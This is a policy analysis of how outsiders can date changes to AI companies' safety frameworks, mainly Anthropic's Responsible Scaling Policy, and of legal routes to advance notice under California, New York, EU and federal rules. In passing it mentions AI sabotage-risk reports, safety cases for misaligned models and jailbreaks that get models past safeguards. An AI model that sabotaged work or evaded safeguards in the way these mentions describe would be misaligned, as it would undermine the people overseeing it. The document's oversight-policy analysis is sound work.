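The third step is the easiest to get wrong, because the first archived copy of a new text shows only that the company had posted it by then. If the archive saved the old text on 3 June and the new one on 11 June, the company posted the change sometime between those dates. More frequent copies narrow the gap. Open Terms Archive, a public record of online policies, has saved 56 documents from 12 AI providers twice a day since 11 November 2025, but a researcher would have to check whether a particular framework is among them.

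A "last updated" date on a web page is poor evidence of when a framework changed, because the update may concern other content on the page. Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, but the policy it links to has been in effect since July. Anthropic has also hosted the current version at two web addresses, so searching the archive for one could miss copies saved from the other.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026

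Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has the most complete public history of these documents. It is voluntary and separate from the framework Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53, so no state deadline applied to the revisions below. They still show how much an outsider can establish when a company keeps good records.

| Version | Effective date in 2026 | Evidence of publication | Main changes | Reason Anthropic gave |
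|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Announcement on the same day | Rewrote the policy and dropped the implied promise to pause | One company's restraint cannot control the risk from a whole industry |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Note on the policy page with the same date | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Note with the same date | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None beyond a description |
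| 3.3 | 26 May | Note with the same date | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To "better track the threat model of concern" |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Version list, and a description in the August Risk Report | Changed the research threshold again and gave fewer staff the unredacted Risk Reports | Reasons for three of its five changes |

The intervals between these versions were 37, 27, 27 and 43 days, so versions 3.1 and 3.2 each lasted less than 30 days. If the state rule had applied and Anthropic had used all the time it allows, each would have been replaced before its publication was due. A reader who saw version 3.0 followed by 3.3 would know that two versions were missing, but the state laws don't require version numbers.

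The dates in the table are mostly Anthropic's own, though GovAI, an outside source, also dates the release of version 3.0 to 24 February. None of the evidence shows a text appearing before its effective date. Anthropic published much faster than the state laws would require, but readers got no time to respond before the changes took effect. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December, 147 days after it took effect.

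### What a text comparison adds

Anthropic's two descriptions of version 3.1 differ. On its policy page, Anthropic lists two minor updates that do not "significantly change the substance", plus smaller edits for style and clarity. The changelog inside the policy includes two points missing from that page. Anthropic lists a third update, to how it uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports (regular publications assessing the danger from its models), and acknowledges that the new research threshold involves "some substantive changes".

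The research threshold is meant to identify the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set it at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold is met if the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling and that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration".

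Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes the second route harder. Progress must now also be double the fastest extended rate the company has observed without significant AI contributions, measured over at least three generations of models. Further acceleration must seem "likely", whereas version 3.1 required only that it could happen. Anthropic explained in the changelog that it did not want the threshold to count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. That is a real justification, but readers have to compare the versions to see that the threshold is now harder to meet.

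The new wording soon mattered. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of the models the company had on 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Because that is so close to 2, the choice of baseline could determine whether the models had crossed the threshold. Nothing public shows that Anthropic changed the wording for that reason.

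Version 3.3 made the weapons threshold harder to meet in one way and easier in another. Version 3.0 covered AI that could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the current text, the AI must be able to substitute for scarce world-class expertise, but the weapons need only have consequences comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic's one-line reason for the change doesn't mention either difference.

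Version 3.0 is the largest revision and the hardest to compare with the version before it, because it has no redline. GovAI's analysis provides much of the missing comparison. For example, GovAI found that Anthropic had dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation. It also found that Anthropic had removed a lower research threshold, which a model would cross if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would then have had to develop a case identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had reduced them.

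On 10 February, two weeks before Anthropic removed the lower threshold, it wrote on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". The difficulty probably did not cause the rewrite, since a full rewrite takes longer than two weeks and Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. But an outsider who read only the announcement would not know to ask whether the difficulty and the removal were connected.

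### Version 2.2 and Claude Opus 4

The May 2025 revision whose timing Greenblatt criticised changed a footnote. Version 2.2, effective 14 May, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The previous text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard.

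Anthropic called the revision "minor" on its policy page and gave its reasons in the changelog. It expected large-scale misuse to come through jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) more often than through stolen weights. It also thought too few employees could carry out such a theft to affect the risk much. The Midas Project's *How Anthropic's AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that last-minute changes had weakened the policy.

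### Changes outside the version history

A company can make an important decision under its framework without changing the framework's text. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The policy text had not changed, so the version list had no entry for the decision. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on the policy page.

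The day before, Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its *Announcements*. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos system card that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall progress. But someone who read only the launch documents would have missed the statement about overall progress.

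The securities filings have an advantage over a policy page because the regulator dates and keeps each version. Zinner compared three versions of the same paragraph, from 26 October, 2 November and 10 November. In the 2 November version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which gave investors, but not readers of the policy page, eight days' notice of the determination. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that Anthropic went public on 19 November. Its regular filings as a listed company will give outsiders another dated record to check.

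Supporting documents also change on their own schedule. In February 2026, Anthropic gave staff a new policy on reporting RSP breaches internally, and it posted the policy publicly on 24 March. Staff had it between 24 and 51 days before the public did. Outsiders know about the gap only because Anthropic mentioned it.

Anthropic's safety goals are in a separate document, its Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed one goal, on finding jailbreaks, on 6 October and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. The two dates let readers distinguish when the goal was met from when the document changed, and few companies provide both for their frameworks.

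### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and published a list of changes with it. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, the list omitted the removal of one provision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the time that the provision required testing fine-tuned versions of models. The wiki is a secondary source, but anyone can check its claim by comparing the two versions of the framework, which are both public.

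OpenAI published its separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, 147 days after SB 53 took effect. During those months, OpenAI must have relied on another document to comply, most likely the Preparedness Framework. An outsider checking a change OpenAI made to its framework in early 2026 should therefore start with that document.

Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework on 4 February 2025 and the third, which added a threshold for harmful manipulation, on 22 September 2025. Version 3.1 followed in 2026. Because the versions were months apart, it is much easier to work out which one applied to a given Gemini model than it is for Anthropic's models in the spring of 2026.

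xAI's history is harder to follow because the document has changed its name. The company published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. The Midas Project noticed in May that the deadline had passed. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published the final text, called the Risk Management Framework, on 20 August. It later replaced this with the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, whose current version took effect on 30 June 2026. A search for the old title would miss the newer texts.

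xAI's June revision is a useful test of California's law, because the company had identified the earlier version as its framework under that law. If xAI approved the new text on the day it took effect, the company had until 30 July to publish it with a justification. An outsider could check the archive for the text and justification, but would have to ask xAI for the approval date.

The public record gives only rough dates for Meta's and Microsoft's frameworks. Both companies published their first frameworks in February 2025. Meta's fuller framework dates from the run-up to the American and European deadlines, and Microsoft's current one dates from 2026. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a directory of company frameworks, is a good place to start looking for later versions.

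The starting date of Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 is better documented. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported its publication on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect, and described Anthropic as the first major AI company to publish such a plan. A news report is better evidence than a date on the company's website, because the company cannot change the report later.

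### Revisions close to a launch

The table lists five revisions that came within ten days of a launch.

| Revision | Effective date, or date on the document | Publication date | Justification | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 2 | 4 February 2025 | Same day | Blog post | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental), one day later |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | 15 April 2025 | Same day | Blog post and changelog | o3 and o4-mini, one day later |
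| Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Same day | Changelog | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Same day | Announcement | Claude Sonnet 4.6, seven days earlier |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Same day | Changelog and note | Claude Mythos Preview (limited release), five days later |

A short gap between a revision and a model launch is weak evidence by itself. If a company launches a model every four weeks, no revision can be more than 14 days from a launch. The content of the change matters more. Version 2.2 of the RSP loosened a security standard that Anthropic was about to apply to Opus 4, so the timing deserved the attention it got. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews, and a reader would learn very little from how close it came to a launch.

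Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 in mid-February, a week before version 3.0 of its policy, so the old version applied to that launch. An outsider who judged the launch by the text on the website in March would have used the wrong rules.

### Groups that track changes

The Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern of companies putting a model's release ahead of commitments that conflict with it. The group also objects that companies grade themselves against standards they wrote. It campaigns for stricter rules, so its judgement of what counts as a violation needs checking, but a dated record of an edit is useful regardless of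 who compiles it.

Automated services cover more documents, but with less judgement. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* tracks 59 AI platforms, keeps old versions and includes safety frameworks. But its recent alerts mostly concern privacy policies and terms of service, and software that detects edits cannot reliably identify whether a threshold has become looser. Zhu's study attempted to do so and found that companies' own accounts of their changes obscured most of the material ones, which is the best reason to do the second step by hand.

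METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, so readers can use it to check whether a revision removed something that most other developers still promise. It is less useful for dating the revision.

None of these groups can fully replace a company's own archive. Open Terms Archive's collection starts in November 2025, after most of the revisions in the table above. If nobody saved a version of a page before the next edit, the public may have no way to read it.

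### What outsiders cannot see

The approval date is usually missing. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the RSP in consultation with the Trust, so there should be a record of each decision, but the company does not publish it. Dates do occasionally become public. Anthropic's archive of Roadmap goals lists 19 February 2026 as the day the company set its goal on jailbreaks, five days before it announced that it would have a Roadmap. This suggests that at least part of the February package was settled before the public saw it, though it does not show when the board approved version 3.0.

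The date of first use is harder still to check, because a company can change its practice without changing the text. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and disclosed two facts that comparing published versions would not have revealed. It had finished a round of tests three days late, and it had replaced some of the test tasks specified in the policy. It acknowledged that one reading of the policy would have required it to update the text when it replaced those tasks.

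Outsiders also cannot see the frameworks and changelogs that signatories give the AI Office, or the redacted passages in the state documents, so they cannot count or date revisions to either.

An outside reviewer with better access may still be unable to share what it learns. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was assessing the pace of research, not the history of a framework, and the dates of board decisions are less sensitive than research data. A reviewer who wanted to publish those dates would still need a similar agreement with the company.

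### What employees can add

An employee may know when staff received new instructions, which is the date outsiders most need. SB 53 protects some employees who go to the authorities. It also requires large developers to give staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous internal channel for reports, and monthly updates on what the company is doing about a report. The company must inform its officers and directors of the reports at least every quarter.

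Little of this reaches the public directly. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymized, aggregated report each year on the disclosures received from these employees. The report might show that several people had reported problems with frameworks without identifying a company or a date. The Attorney General could still use the original disclosures to decide which company's board minutes to request.

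Anthropic has its own channel through which staff can anonymously report breaches of the RSP. At least one of the executives who receive reports must not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. The board gets quarterly updates. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but telling the public is optional. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

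That promise does not release anyone from a duty to protect trade secrets, and it covers criticism better than the publication of documents. A former employee could probably write that staff had started using a new threshold before the board approved it, but would take a greater risk by publishing the internal message that proves it.

Version 3.4 may also have reduced the number of people who could notice, and tell others, that a full Risk Report contradicts the public one. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth, which are reasonable grounds for limiting access. It used to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all its regular-clearance staff. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions.

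## Ways to obtain notice before a change takes effect

Lawmakers in California and New York considered several rules for disclosing changes to a safety framework before both states settled on the 30-day clause. Two earlier versions would have informed a regulator or the public sooner, but neither required notice before a change took effect. Such notice would now have to come from a company's voluntary commitment, a regulator's rule or a new law.

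### Earlier versions of the state laws

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Under the June 2024 version, analysed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), developers would have had to write a "safety and security protocol", the forerunner of today's framework, before training a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power. They would also have had to send the protocol to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, and resend it within 10 business days of any modification.

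That deadline was shorter than SB 53's, and it applied to every modification, so nobody would have had to decide whether an edit was material. But the copy would have gone to a regulator and could have arrived after the change, much as under the EU Code. Later amendments removed the Frontier Model Division. The filing rule does not seem to have played any part in Newsom's veto. He objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

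Industry did not negotiate away a notice period in California's SB 53 in the summer of 2025, because the July draft didn't contain one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a July hearing, shows that the bill already gave developers 30 days to publish a material modification with a justification. The final law kept that clause and its deadline, though lawmakers narrowed much of the text around it. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), shows that they met opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removing public disclosure of developers' assessments of risk from internal use.

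The September version added two requirements that help anyone who wants notice. The July version required developers to write, implement and publish a protocol, and the September version also required them to "comply with" it. Developers also had to describe how they would revisit and update their frameworks, which the July list did not cover. If a company writes a notice period into its framework, it can therefore face a penalty for ignoring it.

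The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closest to requiring advance notice. It would have required a large developer to publish its safety protocol and send a copy to the Attorney General before deploying a frontier model. A developer could still have changed its protocol and used the new version internally without telling anyone first, but it could not easily have launched a model under an unpublished protocol.

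The table applies each version to the earlier example, in which a company raises its biological-weapons threshold on 1 March 2027 and releases a model under it on 10 March.

| Version | Who receives the changed text | Deadline | Last day in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | A state regulator | 10 business days after any modification | 15 March |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft and final law | The public | 30 days after a material modification | 31 March, or 1 April if the state holiday moves it |
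| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | The public and the Attorney General | Before deploying a model | 10 March, before the launch |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | The public | 30 days after a material modification | 31 March |

The 2026 amendment removed New York's earlier deadline. The only document now due before a launch is the transparency report, and developers need not say in it that the framework has changed.

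### A promise in the company's own policy

A company can promise notice even if no law requires it, as Anthropic once did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to updating the public text "before any changes take effect". It set no minimum notice period, so Anthropic could have kept the promise by posting a new version an hour before it took effect.

Anthropic loosened the promise in version 3.0, committing only to share an updated policy "prior to or on its effective date", and kept that wording in version 3.4. The changelog entry for version 3.0 describes a comprehensive rewrite and links to an announcement for the details. Neither that entry nor the one on Anthropic's policy page mentions the looser promise, so a reader would have had to compare the governance sections of the old and new versions to find it.

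Version 2.2 was still in force when Anthropic replaced it, so the older promise applied to the replacement. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, the day it took effect. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic published the text earlier that day or at the moment the change took effect.

Little was lost in practice, because Anthropic had also published version 2.2 on the day it took effect. But under the old wording, a critic could at least argue that same-day publication was too late.

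Even the older promise didn't cover every change in how the company applied its policy. Under version 2.2, if the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of the policy. It would then aim to clarify the wording in the next update. Staff could therefore work under a new interpretation for months before the public read it.

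Anthropic's board approves changes to its safety framework in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which version 2.2 of the framework calls an external body, so the Trust learns of changes early. This consultation is not prior notice as defined here, because the Trust is neither an authority nor the public. But it already lets people outside management comment on a change, and Anthropic could publish the draft at that stage.

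### Making the promise enforceable

Anthropic made its promise in a voluntary policy, so breaking it would not by itself violate SB 53. The same promise would have legal force in the framework that the law requires, because a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty in California and, from January, in New York. Both states require the framework to describe how the company updates it, so the promise could go in that description.

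Suppose the company in the example had promised in its statutory framework to publish every change 30 days before acting on it. It would then break the framework by raising the threshold on 1 March and using it the same day, even though the law's 30-day clause allows it to publish later. An attorney general would need only the publication date and evidence of when the company first used the new threshold, not proof that the threshold was dangerous or that the company missed the statutory deadline.

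A company that promises advance notice can later amend that promise. Neither California nor New York prevents it from deleting a notice period, and the law requires it to disclose the deletion only within 30 days. How much protection remains depends on how the promise is worded.

A company can easily escape a promise to give advance notice if the promise covers only "changes to safeguards". For example, it could delete the promise on 1 March, arguing that a notice period is a procedure and not a safeguard, and raise a threshold in its framework on 2 March. It could then publish both changes at the end of the month, without having given the public advance notice of either.

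A promise to give 30 days' notice of every change, including the promise's own removal, is harder to escape. The company would have to announce the removal in advance, so outsiders would know that changes without notice might follow. If it removed the promise without notice, it would break the framework in force at the time. It could reply that the board's new text replaced the old one immediately, so it committed at most one breach and every later decision complied with the new text. That argument has some merit, because the adopted text probably binds a company even before publication.

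The promise would be stronger if the framework said that no amendment *takes effect* until 30 days after publication. An unpublished amendment would then not yet be part of the framework, and a launch under the new threshold on 10 March would be a second breach. Similarly, in corporate law, courts can treat a change to a company's bylaws as invalid if the company didn't follow the bylaws' own amendment procedure. No court appears to have applied that idea to a safety framework.

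A usable clause would also let the company tighten its rules immediately, as long as it published the change on the same day.

The harder problem is persuading a company to adopt the clause. The company would take on a legal risk that its competitors avoid, and could lose weeks of sales whenever it loosened a rule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that good practices spread anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. He writes that those companies then became much more interested in those practices. This might work for notice periods, since a clear promise is easy to compare across companies, but so far the company with the best-documented promise has loosened it.

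A developer would find it harder to withdraw a promise of notice made in a contract. A large customer could require 30 days' notice before the developer loosens any threshold, and the developer would then need the customer's consent, not just a board vote, to drop the term. A government department buying access to a model could do the same. However, the notice might be confidential, and smaller customers would lack the bargaining power to demand it.

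### What New York's regulator could require

New York's law, unlike California's, allows its regulator to consider further disclosure requirements. Section 1429, in the New York State Senate's text of the amended act, authorises the office within the Department of Financial Services to make rules implementing the act. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency. The section's examples include the transmission of frameworks to the office.

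The more natural reading of "may consider" is that the office may adopt further requirements after considering them. A company might argue that the phrase permits the office only to study such requirements. That argument is unconvincing because the phrase appears in a section headed "Rulemaking authority", and an agency needs no special permission to study something.

It is less clear whether those requirements could include advance notice, mainly because of the 30-day clause. If the office required companies to publish every material change 30 days before acting on it, a company could argue that the legislature had already set the deadline and that an agency cannot replace it. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. Balancing a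 company's speed against the public's chance to object looks like the same kind of choice.

The office would have a stronger legal basis for requiring a confidential filing. The 30-day clause covers only publication, so a filing rule would add a duty without changing the existing one. Section 1429 also names the transmission of frameworks as an example. The office could require each company to file a revised framework, with its planned effective date, on the day the company approves it. The office would then get advance notice whenever a company approved a change before the day it took effect.

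A rule requiring companies to file a week *before* the effective date would be easier to challenge, because it would make them wait. The office could answer that companies could still adopt any text they like and that reports are often due before the event they describe. A short waiting period with an exception for urgent safeguards would probably have a reasonable chance of being upheld in court, but a 30-day public notice period would be much more vulnerable.

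The act's registration requirement is another possible route to advance notice. Large developers need a current disclosure statement to operate in New York. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the company must renew it when that information materially changes. If the office asked each company to identify the framework version in force, a new version might require a renewed statement, and the company might not be allowed to operate without it.

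That would be a powerful sanction, but the argument for it is weaker than the one based on section 1429. The items the act lists for the statement concern the company's identity, owners and contacts, and a court might limit the office to information of that kind. In addition, the duty to renew arises when the information changes, so it would produce notice on the effective date, not before.

A filed framework might not stay confidential. The act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from New York's freedom of information law, but it does not list frameworks. A journalist could request one, and the company would have to rely on general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to withhold it. The office might need the legislature's help to promise confidentiality. This gap helps outsiders, although a request could easily take longer than the notice period.

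Any proposed rule would appear in the *New York State Register*, the state's weekly record of rulemaking. New York's administrative procedure law normally gives the public at least 60 days to comment. Companies would therefore have more notice of a rule than they must currently give the public before changing a framework.

If the office doubted its powers, it could ask for clearer ones in the yearly report it must produce from 1 January 2028, which must include any recommended updates to the act. The legislature could also settle the question through the proposed RAISE Act 2.0, without waiting for that report.

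### Why California needs a new law

California's yearly review is much narrower. It addresses only the definitions that determine which companies the law covers, not when those companies must disclose a change. The Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature.

The stronger power in the July 2025 draft would not have helped either, because it would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation, but not a deadline. Cities cannot require advance notice themselves, because the September amendments preempted local regulation of frontier models.

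A short amendment could borrow the phrase "before, or concurrently with" from the clause on transparency reports. A company would then have to publish a material modification before or when it first acted on it. In the example, the public could read the new threshold on 1 March, nine days before the launch. The company wouldn't have to wait, since it could publish and act on the same day.

This modest rule would remove the period in which a company follows one version of its framework while its website shows another. It would not give anyone time to object before a change takes effect. To provide that time, the legislature would have to set a waiting period, define the effective date and decide which changes would be exempt from it.

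The modest version should be easier to pass because it adds little work for companies, which already have to write the justification and would only have to finish it sooner. SB 53's history also suggests there is support to build on. The Senate passed the bill 37–0, and Anthropic was among its supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted further amendments. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last changes to the bill.

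A bill that passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency measure could take effect immediately, but it would need the votes of two-thirds of each house.

### Guidance or a revised Code in the EU

The European Commission could improve notice to the AI Office through guidance, without changing the Code. The most useful guidance would confirm the limited reading of Measure 1.1, under which a company must decide on each launch using a framework it confirmed at least two weeks earlier. The Code's wording leaves room for doubt about that reading. Guidance could also specify that the "date of change" in a changelog means the day staff start using the new text, so that the AI Office could see whether each notice arrived before or after the change.

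Guidance could not easily turn the five-day deadline into advance notice. Under Measure 1.4, the five days run from confirmation, and the wording cannot be read to require a company to wait before applying an update. The Commission would need to revise the measure, for example by requiring signatories to give the Office access at least five business days before they apply an update. Companies would still send only one document, and the Office could ask for an explanation before the update took effect.

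Such a revision would not inform the public, because notices to the Office are confidential. Informing the public would require a separate deadline in Measure 10.2 for publishing summaries. A review could sensibly consider both measures together, since a company that gives the Office the full text early can also prepare a summary early.

The next review is due by mid-2027. It may not produce a new text quickly, because the first Code took about eight months to go from its first public draft in November 2024 to publication. A company that disliked a waiting period could also decline to sign the new version. The Commission might therefore achieve more with a short period that most signatories accept than with a long one that leads some to leave the Code.

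A European technical standard could also eventually include a notice period. The AI Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, although companies could still show compliance in another way.

### Federal measures

The newest federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that its commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. In Axios, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms more bluntly, saying companies should press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

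None of those three commitments would give the public advance notice of a framework change, but they could produce a better record of changes. A board that oversees safety controls has to decide when to approve a new one, and an auditor can ask for the approval date. If a company had to tell its auditor before loosening a control, at least one outsider would know in time to object.

The White House and the signatories could amend the accord to require advance notice of changes and a record of each change's approval and effective dates. Breaking a voluntary commitment would carry no statutory penalty, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

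Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with access similar to an employee's, might also learn of changes early. Anthropic has begun working with them, and Amodei writes that the accord encourages similar steps across the industry. An evaluator could see a new threshold when staff receive it, or even while it is still a draft. The evaluator's agreement with the company would determine whether they could warn anyone, so it should specify what they may disclose about framework changes and when.

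Amodei also proposes federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of AI self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Notice of framework changes is not among them, but it would fit most easily under risk assessment, because a company's assessments mean something different once it changes its thresholds.

An earlier federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Officials might learn of a dangerous model before its launch, but a company could still change its safety framework without notifying them.

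Federal law could also override the state rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so companies must follow SB 53 unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

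Under New York's act, the office may let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. The act has no such provision for frameworks, so a federal notice rule would apply alongside the 30-day clause unless Congress preempted that clause. If Congress preempted the state laws without adding its own disclosure rule, American law would no longer require developers to publish a changed framework, even after the change takes effect.
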